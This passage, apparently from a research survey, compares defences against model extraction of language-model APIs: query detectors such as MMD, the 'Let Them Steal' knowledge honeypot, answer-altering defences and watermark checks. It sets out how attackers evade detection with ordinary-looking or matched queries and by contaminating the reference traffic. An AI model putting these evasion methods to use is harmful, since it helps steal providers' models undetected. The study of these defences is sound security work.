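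| Pseudo-energy | Distance from clusters of honest queries | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CAP | How widely the queries are spread | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | Distances between neighbouring queries | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance found more of the windows with 5% attack traffic, but it also flagged one honest window in seven, too many for a busy provider to investigate. The older methods look worse in this comparison than in their original results, since PRADA and SEAT were designed for image queries and CAP was designed to alter a model's answers rather than to raise alarms.

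Window size matters as much as the choice of statistic. On five of the pairs, with a 10% attack share, MMD flagged 4.8% of windows when each held 100 queries and 93.6% when each held 1,500. Chance variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to window size, while the signal depends on the square of the attacker's share. A provider therefore needs about four times as many queries to detect an attack share half as large. When an alarm covers many customers, the provider still has to work out which of them caused it.

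### When the queries resemble ordinary use

Krishna and colleagues' Wikipedia queries produced better copies than their random-word queries and were also harder to detect. The next table shows how often MMD flagged a window when the attacker sent 5% of the traffic.

| Victim's task | Random words | Wikipedia queries |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 88.0% | 52.7% |
| MNLI | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| SQuAD | 86.0% | 4.0% |
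| BoolQ | 90.7% | 4.0% |

Detection was worst on SQuAD and BoolQ, whose passages come from Wikipedia. Even when attack queries made up 10% of a window, MMD flagged only 60.7% of windows for SQuAD and 51.3% for BoolQ. At 25%, it flagged all of them.

The pattern is similar for MeaeQ's queries, which also come from Wikipedia. At a 5% share, MMD flagged every window when ordinary customers sent IMDB reviews, but only 28.0% of windows when they sent news articles, which Dai and colleagues consider similar to Wikipedia.

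Attack queries can stand out even when they cover the same subjects as ordinary ones. Model Leeching takes its questions from SQuAD, the same dataset as the ordinary queries in that test, but wraps each one in a long template. MMD flagged every window in which even 5% of the queries came from this attack.

None of the fourteen pairs includes an attacker whose queries come from exactly the same distribution as ordinary use. The expected MMD² for such an attacker would be zero whatever the attacker's share, so the detector would flag windows containing such queries no more often than honest ones.

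An attacker without matched text has to accept a weaker copy to make its queries look ordinary. Liu, Guo and Dong tested versions of MeaeQ that favoured ordinary-looking Wikipedia sentences when attacking an SST-2 victim. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), every simulated campaign that escaped all the detectors gained at least 58% less than a detectable one, because prompts that are both useful and ordinary-looking are scarce. However, even the largest gain among these undetected campaigns was only 18 of 400 test problems.

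Queries that closely match the victim's data can still stand out if the attacker wants to copy only some of the victim's abilities. Each of the repeated prompts that Anthropic described might look normal alone, but focusing so many prompts on those abilities, which makes the attack efficient, also makes it easier to detect.

MMD also depends on clean reference traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong added attack queries to the reference until they made up 1% of it, detection of windows with a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows but only 0.3% of these attack windows, because the attack windows now matched the reference. Honest traffic changes over time, so a provider has to keep updating the reference, and each update could add queries from an undetected attack.

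### A honeypot of useless knowledge

*Let Them Steal* describes a defence that tries to waste the attacker's queries. It targets attacks such as Li and colleagues', which draw new questions from terms in the victim's answers. The defence supplies terms that lead the attacker to accurate but useless information, called a knowledge honeypot.

1. **Collect useless facts.** A chatbot suggests obsolete or obscure topics in the victim's field. In medicine, one is humoral pathology, the old theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. Filters remove topics that share too many terms with the test questions, or that raise a small model's score by more than two points when it trains on them. This leaves 1,500 topics.
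2. **Link them.** The prepared answer on each topic mentions at least three others from the honeypot.
3. **Score each session.** The service calculates a suspicion score from the length of the query, words such as "explain", and the number of queries so far.
4. **Leave a trail.** Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a sentence mentioning a honeypot topic to its normal answers. An attacker who asks about that topic receives the prepared answer, which leads to more of them.

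The victim was GPT-4.1 and the surrogate was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table shows how often they agreed after 500 queries.

| Test | Field | No defence | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 62.3% | 54.1% |
| MedMCQA | Medicine | 50.2% | 42.8% |
| FinQA | Finance | 28.4% | 25.7% |
| ConvFinQA | Finance | 37.8% | 31.2% |
| CaseHOLD | Law | 41.5% | 35.3% |

The honeypot reduced agreement by 6.2 points on average. Four earlier defences reduced it by 0.4 to 1.6 points on average, and lowered accuracy for honest users by 0.4% to 4.8%. *Let Them Steal* reports no loss of accuracy for honest users of the honeypot.

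A 6-point reduction is significant because the attack added little accuracy to begin with. On MedQA, the surrogate was 58.3% accurate without the defence and 50.1% with it. Li and colleagues measured the same Llama model at 49.0% before any training. If that figure also holds in this experiment, the honeypot removed almost all of the attacker's gain.

The effect depends on how the attacker chooses queries, as these MedQA results show.

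| How the attacker chooses queries | Queries spent on the honeypot | Reduction in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From terms in the victim's answers | 75.5% | 7.8 |
| From a fixed pool, by the surrogate's uncertainty | 29.8% | 4.4 |
| By writing tasks that the surrogate does badly | 15.5% | 2.6 |
| From a list fixed in advance | 20.0% | 2.7 |
| By imitating the test questions | 7.7% | 0.9 |

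Against the attacker who imitated the test questions, the reduction was smaller than the variation between runs (1.1 points). These queries seldom raised the suspicion score, and when they did, the attacker did not follow the trail. Like MMD, the honeypot therefore has almost no effect on an attacker with matched text. Some attackers who knew about the defence also weakened it, in one case cutting the reduction to 1.1 points.

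#### The cost to honest users

The claim that honest users lose nothing rests on weak tests. None of 8,242 benchmark questions set off the defence, and neither did any of 500 simulated sessions of 50 questions, but the published formula makes a false alarm impossible in both tests. The score starts at 0.20, and length and wording can each add at most 0.15. The part that grows with the number of queries adds only 0.07 after 50 queries. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.57 in these tests, which is below the threshold of 0.60.

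By the same formula, a student revising for an exam could pass the threshold after about 70 long, explanatory questions. *Let Them Steal* reports no false alarms for simulated students who asked 100 questions, but did not test real customers. Under the formula, an attacker also could not trigger the defence before about the 70th query when the budget is 500. The reported detection came at the fifth query, so the formula cannot fully describe the detector that produced these results.

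A false alarm would do less harm here than under a defence that returns wrong answers, because the student would still get the normal answer, followed by a distracting sentence about an obsolete topic. Building the honeypot also costs only about $5 in API fees per field.

### Six attacks and ten defences

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own defences against attacks they chose. The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues compares several defences under matched conditions. Two of its authors also helped create the MMD detector, but the benchmark's results are less favourable to that detector.

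The benchmark covers six attacks and ten defences, though not every combination. Three of the defences, MMD, PRADA and SEAT, are query detectors, which Liu and colleagues tested on two attacks in batches of 50 queries. One attack used prompts from a pool of mostly real chatbot conversations, with some public test questions. The other was Li and colleagues' attack.

| Detector | Pool prompts flagged | Li and colleagues' queries flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
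|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

No detector flagged more than one of the 20 batches of pool prompts, even though every query in them came from the attacker. Larger batches might have revealed subtler differences, but batches of 50 queries were enough for MMD and SEAT to flag every batch of Li and colleagues' templated questions. The false-alarm rates are rough because the test had only four ordinary batches, so PRADA's 25% rate reflects a single flagged batch.

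Three other defences make the victim's answers less useful for training, whatever text the attacker sends. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) changes how the victim chooses its words, DOGe retrains part of the victim, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each finished answer. The table gives the surrogate's average accuracy on six tests after 1,000 queries. The third attack, SODA, uses the pool prompts but trains the surrogate to prefer the victim's answers to its own.

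| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on pool prompts | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Only Trace Rewriting lowered the copy's accuracy in all three attacks, and by no more than 0.8 points. ADS had the largest single effect, 3.5 points against Li and colleagues' attack, but the SODA copy was slightly more accurate with ADS than without it.

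The remaining four defences aim to prove theft afterwards, so they could in principle work against an attacker with perfectly matched text. Three hide a statistical mark in the victim's answers and look for it in the suspected copy. None of the marks consistently survived the copy's training. One detector, Radioactivity, also produced a false positive: it gave a p-value of about 3 in 100 million for a copy trained on unmarked answers, which a provider would normally read as overwhelming evidence of a mark.

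The last defence, DuFFin, compares a suspect's answers to test questions with the victim's. A copy should agree with the victim more often than an unrelated model. Liu and colleagues compared three copies with each of four models that had not learned from the victim's answers, and the copy agreed with the victim more often in only two of the twelve comparisons. The model that agreed most was an ordinary release from the victim's family, so a provider relying on DuFFin would have accused the wrong model.
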